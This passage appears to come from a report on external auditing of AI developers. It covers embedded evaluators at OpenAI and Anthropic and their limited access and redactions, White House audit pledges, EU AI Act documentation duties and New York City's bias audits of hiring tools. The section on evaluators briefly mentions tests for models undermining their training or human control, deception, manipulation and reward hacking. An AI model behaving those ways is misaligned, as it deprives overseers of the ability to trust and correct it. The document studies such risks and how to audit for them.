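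| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their own training or human control |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the intended task. OpenAI has also signed agreements with METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the overall scope as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, where "alignment" means value alignment.

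None of these descriptions mentions representational bias, energy use or the treatment of data workers. Red-teaming may find toxic outputs or privacy leaks, depending on what the testers try. The priorities are similar to those of earlier outside testing. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* lists tests of long periods of autonomous work, deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory experiments. Reuel and colleagues examined joint evaluations by developers and groups such as METR and Apollo Research, but excluded them from their data because the subjects fell outside all seven social-impact categories.

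This focus is defensible if a model might evade human control, since the harm could be very large. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is insufficient because serious problems can arise during internal use, before release. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. These reasons for embedding evaluators apply well beyond loss of control, including to working conditions and the energy used in training.

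Access also differs between the two companies. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides whether to allow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

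Good access doesn't guarantee detailed publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it contained confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what they removed. Readers therefore know how incomplete the published evidence is, but they have to trust METR's judgment of what was removed.

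Transluce controls its own report on OpenAI, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce plans to report which access requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

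An energy or labour audit could work under similar terms. An evaluator might see the electricity bills and contracts, publish a range for energy used and a judgment on working conditions, and state what the company withheld. A range would be less useful than exact figures but far better than the current lack of disclosure.

Evaluators' independence also depends on who pays them. Transluce accepts computing, equipment and workspace from OpenAI for the pilot, but no other payment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that the funding of independent evaluation is unsettled.

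### The White House deadlines

The American government has set dates for outside audits but has not made the audits compulsory. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would each hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

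The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. They mention model safety but don't list the dimensions to audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who never looks at bias, privacy or energy use. They also don't cover Stability AI or Alibaba, whose image generators and benchmarks appear in much of the research on multi-dimensional audits.

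### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act covers more dimensions, but much of the information goes to regulators instead of the public. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computing used for training, the known or estimated energy consumption, where the training data came from, and any methods they used to detect bias in the data. Regulators can request this documentation, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Developers also need a policy for complying with copyright law.

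These duties partly cover energy, originality and bias. They don't require developers to disclose what data workers earn, and describing a method for finding bias in the data doesn't show how biased a model's outputs are. Models under free and open-source licences are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

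Developers must also evaluate and adversarially test models with systemic risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which they can sign to help show that they comply, explains how. Its safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must consider other risks too, including those to fundamental rights, but ordinary representational bias may not count as systemic. The code generally calls for independent outside evaluators but allows exceptions, such as when a developer can't find qualified ones.

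### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 takes a much narrower approach. An employer that uses an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have had an independent bias audit of it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate

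If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, such as Black women. It doesn't cover age or disability.

Unlike the embedded evaluators, these auditors have to calculate a specified measure of group differences, and the public sees the numbers. The audits the law requires measure who gets selected, so they concern allocative harm, while a representation audit of an image generator measures who appears in pictures. Both kinds of audit compare group shares and can miss failures on other dimensions.

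Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool identifies good candidates. A tool that selected applicants at random would be useless for hiring, but in a large enough sample its impact ratios would be close to 1 and its published audit would look excellent.
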